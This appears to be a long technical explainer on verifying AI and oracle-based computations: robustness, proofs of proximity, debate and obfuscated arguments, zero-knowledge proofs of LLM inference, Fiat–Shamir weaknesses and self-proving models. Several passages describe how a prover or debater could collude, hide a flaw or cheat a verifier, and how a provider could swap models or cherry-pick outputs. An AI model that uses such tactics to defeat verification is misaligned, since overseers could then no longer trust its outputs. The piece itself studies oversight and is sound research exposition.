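A short calculation, which they do not give, shows that majority votes are not enough for the contract. If the procedure asks 101 lawyers about each passage, it collects 404,000 answers, but changing 51 of them reverses the vote on one passage and the verdict. Since 51 is about 0.013% of the answers, the verifier needs nearly 16,000 queries, four times the number of passages. Asking more lawyers doesn't help, because the total number of answers grows as fast as the number needed to reverse a vote.

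To be robust, the procedure would need to ask questions for which a bad contract produces many bad answers. One open problem Chen and colleagues list is to describe formally which tasks redundancy can make robust. They also want experiments to find out which realistic oversight tasks are already robust.

### Proofs of proximity

A hash tree binds only provers that cannot find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Chen and colleagues' Theorems 4.1 and 4.5 give soundness even against provers with unlimited computing power.

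Without a commitment, simple spot checks fail because the prover could claim a false output and still give the true entry at every position the verifier picks. The verifier needs a way to connect the claimed output to the entries it checks, and an *interactive proof of proximity* provides one. The verifier reads only a few positions of a long string, as in the protocol of Chen, Hong and colleagues for long computations. It almost certainly rejects if at least a fraction ε of the string would have to change for the string to have some required property. The best known construction, by Rothblum and Rothblum, needs a number of look-ups proportional to 1/ε, and the verifier can leave them all until the end.

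Theorem 4.1 covers nonadaptive queries. The string is the true list Q of questions and answers, and the property is that C outputs 1 when it uses the list. If the prover's claim is false, robustness guarantees that Q is far from every list with this property, so the verifier would reject if it could look up entries of Q.

But only the prover has the list, so the verifier requests the entries it needs and checks each answer by querying O. The parties then run GKR to confirm that C makes those queries, which is possible because nonadaptive queries depend only on x. Entries that pass both checks are the true entries of Q, so the verifier can use them as if it had looked them up itself.

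### Why several levels need checksums

Now suppose there are two levels, with lists Q₁ and Q₂. GKR cannot confirm the questions in Q₂, because they depend on oracle answers in Q₁. Chen and colleagues describe a first attempt that uses a second proof of proximity to show that these questions follow from x and Q₁.

This attempt fails because a proof of proximity shows only that the questions follow from *some* list close to Q₁. Suppose one answer in Q₁ determines what "delivery" means, and every question in Q₂ depends on it. The prover can change this one answer to get an entirely different version of Q₂, and it can wait to see which entries the verifier requests before choosing a version.

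If the prover may change 10,000 of a million answers, there are more than 10^24,000 ways to choose which ones. The soundness bound applies to a string that is fixed before the proof begins, so it gives no protection against a prover that can later choose among this many versions of the string.

To repair the protocol, Chen and colleagues have the prover send a checksum of each level's list at the start. Among all the lists that differ from a given list in at most ρ entries, no two have the same checksum.

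For ρ = 1 and a list of fewer than 97 numbers modulo 97, two sums are enough:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ and 1·a₁ + 2·a₂ + … + k·aₖ.

The list 1, 0, 1, 1 has the checksum (3, 8). Two lists that are each one change away from it differ from each other in at most two positions, i and j, by amounts u and v. If their checksums agree, then u + v = 0 and iu + jv = 0. Substituting v = −u gives (i − j)u = 0, so u and v are both zero and the lists are identical. For larger ρ, the checksum uses 2ρ sums of this kind, with higher powers of the position as weights.

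Each proof of proximity must now also show that the lists match their checksums. At most one list close to Q₁ matches its checksum, so the prover can no longer choose among the nearby lists. That list determines the questions of level 2, and O determines their true answers. At most one list close to those questions and answers matches the next checksum, and the same holds at each later level. If the verifier accepts, the lists behind the output are almost certainly ε-close to the true ones in the level-by-level sense, and robustness implies that the claim is true.

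No amount of computing power lets the prover get around these checksums, but they are long. For a million answers and ε = 1%, ρ is 10,000, so a checksum contains at least 20,000 field elements, while the root of a hash tree takes only 32 bytes.

### What the robust protocols cost

In the table, D is the circuit's depth, d the number of levels of oracle gates, m the maximum number of bits in a question, λ the security parameter, and σ a number the parties choose, which sets the soundness error. The entries for the two proofs omit constants and logarithmic factors.

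| | Theorem 4.1 | Theorem 4.5 | Theorem 4.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive queries | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sound against | Any prover | Any prover | Polynomial-time provers |
| Soundness error | 2^(−σ) | 2^(−σ) | 1/2 |
| Verifier's oracle queries | σ/ε | σd/ε | 2/ε |
| Rounds | D | dD | Constant |
| Communication | σm(εℓD + 1/ε) | σdm(εℓD + 1/ε) | (poly(λ) + m)/ε |

For the two proofs, the verifier's running time also includes the term εℓD, which grows with the length of the computation. With ℓ = 1,000,000 oracle gates, depth D = 30 and ε = 1%, this term is 300,000, while 1/ε is 100. Once the depth exceeds 1/ε, the term exceeds ℓ, so the proofs still save oracle queries but may not save computing time.

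The verifier can also run the proofs with a smaller ε than the circuit allows, since a circuit that tolerates 1% of wrong answers also tolerates fewer. This makes εℓD smaller and 1/ε larger. In the example, both are about 5,500 when ε is 0.018%. A verifier that looks up records in a database might prefer this setting, while one that consults lawyers would keep ε at 1% and let the computer do more work.

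### Two provers who compete

Debate does not require the computation to be robust. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a contest between two AI models with a human judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a protocol for any computation of T steps with an oracle. Prover A defends the claim and prover B attacks it:

1. A writes out every step of the computation, including each question to the oracle and its answer.
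2. B names one step that it considers wrong.
3. The verifier reads that step and the entries it depends on, and checks it with at most one oracle query. A wins if the step is correct.

If the claim is true, A can write a transcript with no errors for B to point to. If the claim is false, at least one step either misreports an oracle answer or does not follow from the entries before it, and B can find that step by running the computation itself. In the "delivery" example, B identifies the false answer about what the word means, and the verifier asks a lawyer that question.

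This works for every oracle, so the result relativizes. The verifier needs only one query even for the parity of a million random answers, because B knows which answer A reversed.

For a computation that uses little memory, A does not have to write out every step. A states the contents of the memory halfway through, B says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until one step is left. With a million steps, this leads the verifier to the error in 20 rounds. The single-prover protocol for parity also works by halving, but the verifier picks each half at random, so it almost never ends at the error.

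### What debate assumes about the provers

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorems, an honest debater needs only about T log T steps to win against an opponent with unlimited computing power. But soundness depends on B, because the verifier accepts a false claim if B overlooks the error or cooperates with A to hide it. The soundness of the single-prover protocols does not depend on anyone's honesty.

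Developers would train the two models in a zero-sum game, rewarding B when A loses. After training, they would run the debate without human answers and trust A's output unless B objects. Chen and colleagues doubt that this is realistic, because it requires both models to have the right incentives and equal ability, and one of them to be truthful.

The theorems don't require equal computing power, but they do require the honest debater to be able to carry out the whole computation and predict every human answer in it. A weaker model that predicts people badly could lose even when defending the truth.

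People also disagree with one another, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a second protocol, in which A states the probability of a yes for each question. The debaters then use random numbers from both sides to draw an answer with that probability. B can stop the debate if A misstates a probability, and the verifier then puts that question to many people.

This protocol needs a condition similar to robustness. If the probability of a yes answer changes by at most δ for every question, the probability that the computation outputs 1 must change by at most Kδ. The number of queries then grows with K² and does not depend on T.

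Majority votes lower K, although they do not make the contract robust. If the procedure asks one lawyer about each of the 4,000 passages, K can be as high as 4,000, because small doubts about every passage add up. If it takes the majority vote of 101 lawyers on each passage, and at least 90% of them agree about every passage, K falls to about 4. But the constants in the published protocol are large. Even for K = 1, the verifier collects about 20 million answers to the disputed question, so the theorem guarantees savings only for very long computations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not try to minimize the number of answers, and their computer-checked version of the proof has different constants.

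### How much the judge has to read

Counting oracle queries leaves out the time the verifier spends reading the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count every bit that the verifier reads from the input and the transcript. They show that log₂ s + 3 bits are enough for a function that a circuit of s gates can compute. Debater A writes down the value of every gate, and debater B names one gate. With 2³⁰ gates, or about a billion, the verifier reads 30 bits to identify that gate and 3 bits for the values of the gate and its two inputs.

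This is close to the fewest bits a verifier can read. A verifier that reads k bits, choosing each position based on the bits it has already read, can reach at most 2^k − 1 different positions across all inputs. If the function depends on all n bits of its input, the verifier must be able to reach every one of them, so k must be at least log₂ n, which is 20 bits for an input of a million bits. Letting the verifier use randomness and err up to a third of the time lowers this bound by at most 3 bits.

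The paper also proves that debates in which the verifier reads O(log n) bits can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. These are the problems that a program can solve with polynomial memory and a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the input's length.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and do not include questions to people. The paper leaves open how questions about human values would change the totals.

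### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The simple debate protocol requires A to write out the computation in steps that people can judge, and there may be far too many of them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers AI systems that take larger steps, which a person could follow only after breaking them into smaller ones. Suppose a system solves a problem in 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 steps that people can judge, so the full transcript has a million steps. In a *recursive debate*, A writes out its own 1,000 steps, B disputes one, and A expands only that one, so A writes 2,000 steps in total.

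This saving depends on B being able to tell which step is wrong. An *obfuscated argument* is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, gives an example from testing whether a number is prime.

Suppose A claims that a 2,000-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use fast tests to determine that the number is not prime, but these tests do not find its factors. A divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of the 2,000-digit number into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of the 1,000 claims is false. If B could always find the false one, the debaters could keep dividing that range until they had a factor, but nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers. B therefore knows that one of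 the claims is false but has to guess which, and it will guess wrong 999 times out of 1,000.

In the prover-estimator protocol, A divides the question into subclaims and B estimates the probability that each is true, so B no longer has to find the flaw. A then picks one subclaim and says whether B's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

With 1,000 subclaims, B can give each a probability of 99.9%. B then expects one to be false on average, so B does not have to accept the conclusion. To win, A would have to show that one of the estimates is wrong, but A doesn't know any better than B which subclaim is false. B's estimates only have to be good enough that A, with its limited computing power, cannot tell them apart from the truth.

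The same defence can defeat an honest A. Suppose all 1,000 subclaims are true, but B cannot verify them. Estimates of 99.9% still look reasonable, and the conclusion does not follow from them. The protocol therefore needs a *stability* condition: roughly, an argument must not depend on arbitrarily small changes in the estimated probabilities. An argument that needs only 600 of the 1,000 subclaims to be true can meet this condition, but one that needs all of them does not.

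When stability fails, dishonest debaters still gain nothing, but true claims may go unproved. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, their summary of the work, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) therefore call stability "required for usefulness, but not for safety".

It may be hard to know when an argument is stable. One way to get stability is to support each subclaim with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote among them. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* is a post about what happens when the evidence is not independent. Its author does not work on debate and had not had the analysis checked. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had already acknowledged that queries to the oracle cannot verify independence, and list this as an open problem.

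Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments in 2020, was impressed by the formal model, but she did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts.

The following table compares debate, in its simple form with fixed answers, with the protocols that use a single prover.

| | Low-degree oracle (Theorem 5.4) | Robust computation | Debate |
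|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The oracle is a low-degree polynomial, and someone can answer queries at non-Boolean points | Changing a fraction ε of the answers never changes the output | One debater is honest and can find any error |
| What the assumption concerns | The oracle | The computation | The two provers |
| Verifier's oracle queries | 1 | 2/ε for the argument, about σd/ε for the proof | At most 1 |
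| Soundness | Against polynomial-time provers | Against polynomial-time provers for the argument, any prover for the proof | Against any dishonest debater, if its opponent is honest |
| What breaks it | Wrong or missing values at non-Boolean points, or an efficient way to solve SIS | A few answers that decide the output, or, for the argument, broken cryptography | Debaters who cooperate, or a flaw that the honest debater cannot find |

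## How far does this reach for neural-network outputs?

A neural network turns an input into an output by a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and a few other functions. The numbers it multiplies by are its *weights*. Anyone who has the weights can write the whole computation as a circuit, so the network does not have to be treated as an oracle.

### A network as a computation and as an oracle

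Suppose a company claims that its model output "approve" for a contract. If the verifier knows the weights, this is a claim about an ordinary circuit with no oracle, and GKR applies. If the weights are secret, the company can publish a commitment to them. It then proves another statement that involves no oracle, namely that it knows weights that match the commitment and produce this output.

The network becomes an oracle when a computation consults it through an interface and its owner proves nothing. For instance, a procedure might send each of the contract's 4,000 passages to a hosted model and combine the replies. Theorem 5.4 would apply only if the model's replies came from a low-degree polynomial over a finite field and someone answered queries at non-Boolean points. The interface accepts only text, so it cannot answer those queries. The owner cannot compute the answers from a table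 of all possible replies either, because the table would be far too long to read.

The network's own formula has far too high a degree for the owner to extend it instead. Many networks use the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. On the 16-bit integers, from −32,768 to 32,767, ReLU is zero at 32,769 inputs. A polynomial that matches ReLU on all of these integers has at least that many roots, so its degree is at least 32,769. Passing a value through 32 such polynomials in a row gives a formula of degree above 2⁴⁸⁰, while the fields in these protocols have around 2⁶¹ to 2²⁵⁶ elements.

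A finite field has no useful notion of closeness, so a polynomial that returns 29 where the network returns 28 is wrong at that point. Approximating the network over the real numbers by a polynomial of modest degree therefore does not help, even if the approximation is close on the inputs people care about. Chen and colleagues describe their protocol for low-degree oracles as a first step toward oracles that a simple class of machine learning models can learn, but they do not give a protocol for those.

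When the owner cooperates, it is therefore more promising to prove the network's computation directly.

### Checking a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. Thaler found a way to apply sum-check to a whole matrix product at once, without a layer of gates for the individual multiplications.

Let A and B be matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, and let C be their product. Each entry of C is

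C(i, j) = Σ A(i, k) · B(k, j),

where k runs over all 4,096 positions. Since 4,096 = 2¹², row and column numbers have 12 bits each, and every matrix is a function on 24 bits. Their multilinear extensions satisfy

C̃(x, y) = Σ Ã(x, k) · B̃(k, y),

where k runs over all 12-bit strings, and x and y can be any lists of 12 field elements. The equation holds at every point for the same reason as GKR's layer equation.

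To check a claimed product, the parties proceed as follows:

1. The prover sends C. The verifier picks random x and y and computes C̃(x, y).
2. The parties run sum-check on the right-hand side. This takes 12 rounds, and the prover's polynomials have degree 2.
3. The challenges form a random point z. The verifier computes Ã(x, z) and B̃(z, y) and compares their product with the prover's last value.

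A 2 × 2 example shows the steps. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Modulo 97, the extensions are

Ã(x, k) = 1 + 2x + k, B̃(k, y) = 5 + 2k + y, and C̃(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy.

At x = 10 and y = 20, C̃ equals 1,119, which is 52 modulo 97. The prover sends (21 + k)(25 + 2k), which reduces to 2k² + 67k + 40. Its values at 0 and 1 are 40 and 12, which add up to 52. The verifier sends the challenge 5, where the polynomial equals 37. It then computes Ã(10, 5) = 26 and B̃(5, 20) = 35, whose product is 910, or 37 modulo 97. If the prover had claimed that the last entry of C was 51 instead of 50, the verifier would have started from 58, and the true polynomial would have failed the first check.

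Multiplying the large matrices by the usual method takes 4,096³ multiplications, or about 68.7 billion. The verifier instead evaluates three extensions with about 16.8 million entries each. At roughly one multiplication per entry, this takes about 50 million multiplications, less than a thousandth as many. The prover sends 36 field elements besides C itself. With arithmetic modulo 2⁶¹ − 1, the soundness error is at most 48/(2⁶¹ − 1), or about 2 in 10¹⁷. Half of this bound comes from the random choice of x and y and half from sum-check.

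The prover's extra work is small too. Once x and y are fixed, it needs only the 4,096 values Ã(x, k) and the 4,096 values B̃(k, y). Computing them takes about 34 million multiplications, or 0.05% of the number needed to multiply the matrices.

A verifier that has all three matrices can check the product without a prover by picking a random vector v and testing whether A(Bv) = Cv. This test, which Rūsiņš Freivalds found in the 1970s, also takes about 50 million multiplications. Sum-check is more useful inside a longer computation, where C is an intermediate result that the verifier never sees. It reduces a claim about one value of C̃ to claims about one value of Ã and one value of B̃. In a network, A usually contains the previous layer's results and B contains weights. The claim about Ã passes down to the previous layer, as in GKR, and the prover settles the claim about B̃ by opening a polynomial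 commitment to the weights.

*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), a proof system for language models, uses a commitment scheme in which the verifier's work grows with the square root of the number of committed entries. For a matrix of 16.8 million weights, that square root is 4,096.

### Rounding and activation functions

Networks compute with fractions, but a finite field contains only whole numbers. Sun and colleagues multiply every number by 2¹⁶ = 65,536 and round the result, so 1.5 becomes 98,304 and 2.25 becomes 147,456. Their product, 14,495,514,624, represents 3.375 at a scale of 2³². The prover has to divide the product by 65,536 to restore the original scale, which gives 221,184. Without this division, the scale would exceed the size of a 254-bit field after 15 multiplications in a row.

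Division with rounding is not a low-degree polynomial, so sum-check cannot verify it directly. But the prover can supply the quotient and remainder, and the verifier can easily check that number = 65,536 · quotient + remainder. The prover must also show that the remainder lies between 0 and 65,535, because otherwise it could pick almost any quotient.

Activation functions cause similar trouble. A network applies a function such as ReLU to each value between matrix multiplications, since otherwise the matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix. SafetyNets, a system from 2017, avoided the problem by using networks whose activation function is squaring, so that they consist entirely of additions and multiplications. Language models use other activation functions, which a proof about an existing model cannot replace.

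The older solution splits each number into bits and verifies the function as a Boolean circuit. For a 16-bit number, the prover has to handle 16 extra values and prove that each is 0 or 1.

### Lookup arguments

A *lookup argument* proves that every number in a secret list appears in a public table. For example, a prover can show that a remainder is in range by using a table of the numbers from 0 to 65,535.

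Suppose the table is 0, 1, 2, 3 and the secret list is 2, 0, 2, 3. The prover counts how often each table entry occurs, which gives 1, 0, 2 and 1. Then

1/(X + 2) + 1/X + 1/(X + 2) + 1/(X + 3) = 1/X + 2/(X + 2) + 1/(X + 3).

The left side has one fraction per list entry, and the right side has one per table entry, multiplied by its count. If the list contained a 5, the left side would include 1/(X + 5), which no choice of counts could produce on the right.

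The prover commits to the list and the counts, and the verifier then picks a random value β for X. If some list entry is missing from the table, clearing the denominators gives two different polynomials. With D list entries and N table entries, their degree is below D + N, so they agree at fewer than D + N values of β. For eight million list entries, a 16-bit table and a field of about 2²⁵⁴ elements, the chance that the verifier picks one of these values is below 1 in 10⁶⁹.

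The prover commits to a value for each fraction, such as a = 1/(β + s) for a list entry s. The condition a · (β + s) = 1 is a polynomial equation, so the verifier can use sum-check to verify all these conditions and the two totals without adding up the fractions itself. The prover's work is proportional to the length of the list. Sun and colleagues chose this form because a graphics processor (GPU) can process all the entries in parallel, whereas earlier lookup arguments processed them largely in sequence.

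The same method verifies an activation function φ. The table now lists the pairs (x, φ(x)). The verifier picks a random α, and each pair becomes the single number x + α · φ(x). Two different pairs give the same number for at most one α. The table needs 65,536 rows for a function of one 16-bit number and more than four billion for a function of two.

### Softmax

*Softmax* depends on thousands of numbers at once. Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model computes a score against each token it may draw on, and softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

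softmax(z₁, …, zₙ)ᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)).

With 2,048 tokens, no table could list all combinations of scores. Sun and colleagues get around this in three steps:

1. The prover subtracts the same constant from all the scores in a row. This doesn't change the softmax, because it divides the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. The prover picks the constant that makes the exponentials add up to 1, so that the denominator disappears.
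2. The prover splits each shifted score into digits and looks up the exponential of each digit separately. For example, e^(−3.47) = e^(−3) · e^(−0.4) · e^(−0.07), so three tables with ten rows each replace one table with a thousand rows.
3. The verifier checks that each row adds up to 1. It does not have to check how the prover found the constant, since any other constant would give a different sum.

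Their system uses five digits of 16 bits each. It ignores the three least significant, which together change the exponential by at most about 1 part in 65,000.

Because of rounding, the rows add up to 1 only approximately, so the verifier has to allow a small error. Sun and colleagues set the tolerance so that the total error in the output is about 0.01, similar to the error from the 16-bit arithmetic these models normally run in. They also measured how well the rounded models predict ordinary text, using perplexity (lower is better). For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, it rose from 6.520 to 6.528.

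Normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size, divides by a square root and so also needs lookups. The prover spends most of its time on these operations, not on multiplying by the weight matrices. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) breaks down the proving time for four models with between one and two billion parameters and inputs of 512 tokens. Softmax takes 56 to 64% of the total. Multiplication by the weight matrices takes only 4.1 to 6.0 seconds per model, normalization 2.6 to 3.1 seconds, and activation functions 3.0 to 5.0 seconds.

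The reason is the number of scores, which grows with the square of the input's length. For a 512-token input, a model with 32 attention heads (parallel copies of the scoring step) computes 32 · 512² scores per layer, or about 8.4 million. It computes 16 times as many for 2,048 tokens.

### What proofs of inference cost

Running a trained network on an input is called *inference*. Proofs of inference began with image recognition. Sun and colleagues report that zkCNN (2021), which adapted GKR to the convolutions in image models, took less than two minutes to prove a result from a network that was a standard size at the time. The first system to handle the language model GPT-2 ran out of memory on models with more than GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters. zkLLM handled models almost ten times as large, and its developers estimate that it is about 50 times as fast as that first system.

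The table gives their measurements for inputs of 2,048 tokens on one Nvidia A100 GPU. The number in each model's name is its parameter count.

| Model | Prover time | Proof size | Verifier time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 73.9 s | 141 kB | 0.34 s |
| OPT-1.3B | 221 s | 147 kB | 0.90 s |
| OPT-13B | 713 s | 160 kB | 3.71 s |
| Llama-2-7B | 620 s | 183 kB | 2.36 s |
| Llama-2-13B | 803 s | 188 kB | 3.95 s |

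The owner also has to commit to the weights once per model. For Llama-2-13B this takes 986 seconds and produces an 11 MB commitment.

Across the OPT models, proving time grows only about tenfold when the number of parameters grows 104-fold. *zkLLMPoT* reports a similar trend, from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds over the same range of sizes, although it interpolates some of these times from smaller measurements. It is designed to prove claims about how someone trained a model, which Sun and colleagues had expected to be impractical for language models. Its timings are for a single 512-token challenge, so they do not show how long it would take to prove every step of a training run.

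By a rough estimate, proving takes more than 2,000 times as long as plain inference on the same GPU. A model with 13 billion parameters performs about 26 billion operations per token, or 53 trillion for 2,048 tokens. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At half that speed, inference takes about a third of a second, compared with 803 seconds for the proof. The true factor may differ from this estimate, but it is unlikely to be below a thousand.

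By the same estimate, a verifier with its own A100 and a copy of the weights could rerun the model in less time than the 3.95 seconds it takes to check the proof. Proofs of inference are therefore most useful when the weights are secret or the verifier has no suitable hardware. zkLLM can be used with secret weights because its proofs are *zero-knowledge*, meaning that they reveal nothing about the weights.

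If a hosted Llama-2-13B judged each of the contract's 4,000 passages, proving all the judgments would take one A100 about 37 days. A hundred A100s could do it in nine hours. Checking the proofs one by one would take about four and a half hours. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and later models are often larger and accept much longer inputs.

Newer systems try to reduce this overhead in different ways, and they are hard to rank because they report different measurements. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately. The prover publishes a fingerprint of the values passed between each pair of adjacent layers, and each layer's proof refers only to the fingerprints before and after it. With one machine per layer, the total time is the time for plain inference plus the time to prove the slowest layer. Each layer's proof is about 6.9 kB for layers up to 768 numbers wide, a small width by current standards.

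*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives up full verification. The prover commits to every intermediate value with a hash tree and reveals only the values of neurons along a path through the network. In a comparison on Llama-2-7B, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and revealing each value took about 0.007 milliseconds more, whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds for its proof. Sun and colleagues themselves report 620 seconds for this model. Verification took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM, but the proof was about 3.4 MB, compared with zkLLM's 183 kB.

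This is a spot check, like reading 40 of a contract's 4,000 passages, so it misses any error away from the chosen path. It can deter a company from running a different model on many requests, since each request risks exposure. It gives much less assurance that no single value was altered in one important answer.

### Removing the live verifier

In sum-check, the verifier must send fresh random challenges during the proof. A company with millions of users would rather attach one finished proof to each answer. The standard way to do this is the *Fiat–Shamir transformation* (1986). The prover computes each challenge itself by hashing all its messages so far, and anyone can recompute the challenges later. For example, *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, presents a non-interactive system for language models.

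A cheating prover can now keep changing its first message in private until it gets challenges that suit it. With a soundness error of 2 in 10¹⁷, a trillion attempts raise its chance of success to about 2 in 100,000. Designers can counter this by using a larger field.

Cryptographers usually prove the Fiat–Shamir transformation secure by treating the hash function as a random oracle. But a real hash function is a public program, so the computation being proved can include a copy of it and work out the challenges in advance. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that for a standard GKR-based proof system, whatever hash function one chooses, someone can design a circuit for which the verifier accepts a false output. Using a larger field does not solve this problem. In *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains the result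 and concludes more generally that idealized models can make people confident in schemes that are completely insecure in practice.

Others expect less practical damage. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the paper exciting as theory but doesn't expect it to lead to real attacks. Researchers have published dozens of papers on odd cases where the transformation fails, and he considers the new cases only slightly less contrived. Some cryptographers have responded by changing the transformation to include a puzzle that takes computing work to solve. They prove the new version secure in a formal model that covers the known kind of attack, so breaking it would require a different kind.

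The attack needs a circuit designed for the purpose, and a company that must use a published neural-network architecture cannot freely design one. But it does choose the weights, and the finding does not settle whether suitable weights could have the same effect. The finding does not affect the interactive versions of these protocols, where a live verifier picks the challenges.

### What such a proof establishes

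A valid proof of inference shows that the committed model produced a given output on a given input, up to rounding and the soundness error. It does not show that the output is right, so the proof is just as valid when the model wrongly approves a harmful contract.

This is still useful when people have reason to suspect that outputs didn't come from the promised model. Qu and colleagues note that a provider might save money by secretly running a smaller model than the one its customers pay for. Sun and colleagues imagine law enforcement testing a hosted model for illegal output, where the company might doctor the replies. An auditor could also test a model thoroughly once and publish a commitment to it. Users could then confirm that their answers come from the audited model, though the proof would not show how that model did on the tests.

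Language models usually pick each token at random, according to the probabilities they compute. A company could therefore generate a thousand answers, keep the one it prefers and truthfully prove that its model produced it. To prevent this, the statement being proved has to fix the random choices too, for instance by deriving them from a number that the verifier picks. Providers also often add hidden instructions to a user's prompt. The proof should cover a commitment to those instructions, or the user will not know which input the model received.

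### Models that prove their answers

For some tasks, one can prove that the answer is correct without checking how the model found it. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train *self-proving models*, which give an answer and then act as the prover in an interactive proof that the answer is right. The verifier is an ordinary program that people write for the task and prove sound.

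Completeness is weaker than in the classical definition, because a trained model will sometimes fail to prove a correct answer. Amit and colleagues therefore measure a model's *verifiability*, the probability that it convinces the verifier on a random input. If the verifier has soundness error s, a model with verifiability β answers correctly with probability at least β − s.

They tested the idea on the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 240 and 46 is 2, the model supplies the whole numbers −9 and 47, because

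−9 · 240 + 47 · 46 = 2.

Any number that divides both 240 and 46 must also divide the left side, so no common divisor exceeds 2. The verifier only has to check this equation and confirm that 2 divides both numbers. It never accepts a wrong answer, so its soundness error is zero.

Amit and colleagues trained small language models, with 6.3 million parameters each, and tested them on 1,000 new pairs of numbers:

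| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Imitating accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards when the verifier accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitating accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The second model answered almost every question correctly but could prove only 60% of its answers. About 97% of the answers the verifier rejected were therefore right. A rejection is a reason to ask again or use another model, but it is weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

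Training with rewards needs no example proofs, but the model has to succeed sometimes from the start, because it learns only from proofs that the verifier accepts. It also took four million rounds of training, compared with 100,000 for imitation. The intermediate steps that helped most came from Euclid's algorithm, the usual method for finding these divisors. The model must have learned something beyond the steps it was shown, because it also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than its training examples contained.

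Any task with an interactive proof could in principle have a self-proving model. Doubly efficient proofs such as GKR are especially convenient because running the honest prover generates training examples. With Amit and colleagues' methods, however, each task needs its own verifier and its own trained model, and computing greatest common divisors is far simpler than the tasks that worry developers of advanced AI.

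A self-proving model does not need a commitment to its weights. The proof concerns only the answer, so the verifier can accept an answer from an unknown or even malicious model. But someone must be able to define a correct answer precisely enough to write the verifier. Chen and colleagues note that self-proving models cover computations that already have interactive proofs. For the contract, a correct answer is one that competent lawyers would approve, so the verifier still has to consult people.

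## Can human judgment be treated as a low-degree oracle?

If people's judgments formed a low-degree polynomial that someone could evaluate at any field point, Theorem 5.4 would let the verifier check the contract with one query. Chen and colleagues do not claim that human judgment has this form. Their example of a low-degree oracle is a database. They bring up human judgment when discussing robustness, because people make mistakes, and a verdict that a few mistakes could change would not mean much.

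### What a person cannot answer

Suppose each question to a lawyer describes a passage by 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether it sets a deadline and whether it defines its terms, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. At a random field point, the features have values like 3 or 4 × 10¹⁷, which don't describe any passage. Even 1/2 can't mean that a feature is half present, because modulo 97, for example, 1/2 is 49, and a finite field has no order that would put 49 between 0 and 1. This obstacle is the main reason for the rule of thumb that a result must relativize to matter for AI safety.

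People also disagree about ordinary questions. In tests of *SteuerLLM* (2026), a language model for German tax law, three graders with a background in the subject scored the same 20 statements and all agreed on only 3. Experts who compared work from their own occupations for *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, agreed 71% of the time. One could define the oracle as the majority view of a fixed group, which gives a single answer to each question, but those answers need not follow a low-degree polynomial.

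### A judge with a simple rule

The polynomial view works best for a judge who follows a simple rule exactly. Suppose the verdict, either a yes or no or a numerical score, is a polynomial of degree at most k in m yes-or-no features. With k = 3, the verdict is a sum of contributions from only single features, pairs and triples.

The answers to questions with at most k features present then determine all the others. The verdict on a passage with no features is the constant term. The verdict on a passage with only the first feature is the constant term plus the coefficient of x₁, so subtraction gives that coefficient. If we go on in order of the number of features, each question brings in exactly one new coefficient. For m = 30 and k = 3, this takes

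1 + 30 + 435 + 4,060 = 4,526

questions, out of 2³⁰ possible ones, or more than a billion.

The delivery clause has m = 3 and k = 2. Seven of its eight possible questions have at most two features present. Of these, the verdict is yes for (0,0,1), (1,1,0) and (0,1,1), and no for the other four. These answers give the polynomial c + ab − ac, which correctly predicts a yes for (1,1,1).

With 30 features, computing the polynomial's value at a field point takes about 9,000 multiplications, so the verifier could answer the query in Theorem 5.4 itself. It no longer needs the theorem, though, because the 4,526 coefficients give a formula for the judge, and substituting this formula for every oracle gate turns C into an ordinary circuit. Kilian's argument can then verify the computation without an oracle, as can GKR if the circuit is shallow. Learning the formula takes 453 hours at six minutes a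 question, and reviewing one contract takes 400 hours, so learning the formula saves time from the second contract onwards.

One wrong answer can spoil the formula's prediction. To predict the verdict on a passage with all 30 features, the formula multiplies the answer for the passage with no features by −3,654, so an error of 1 in that answer shifts the prediction by 3,654. If lawyers get 1% of the questions wrong, about 45 of the 4,526 answers will be wrong. Querying along random lines corrects errors in a database's extension, but it requires answers at field points.

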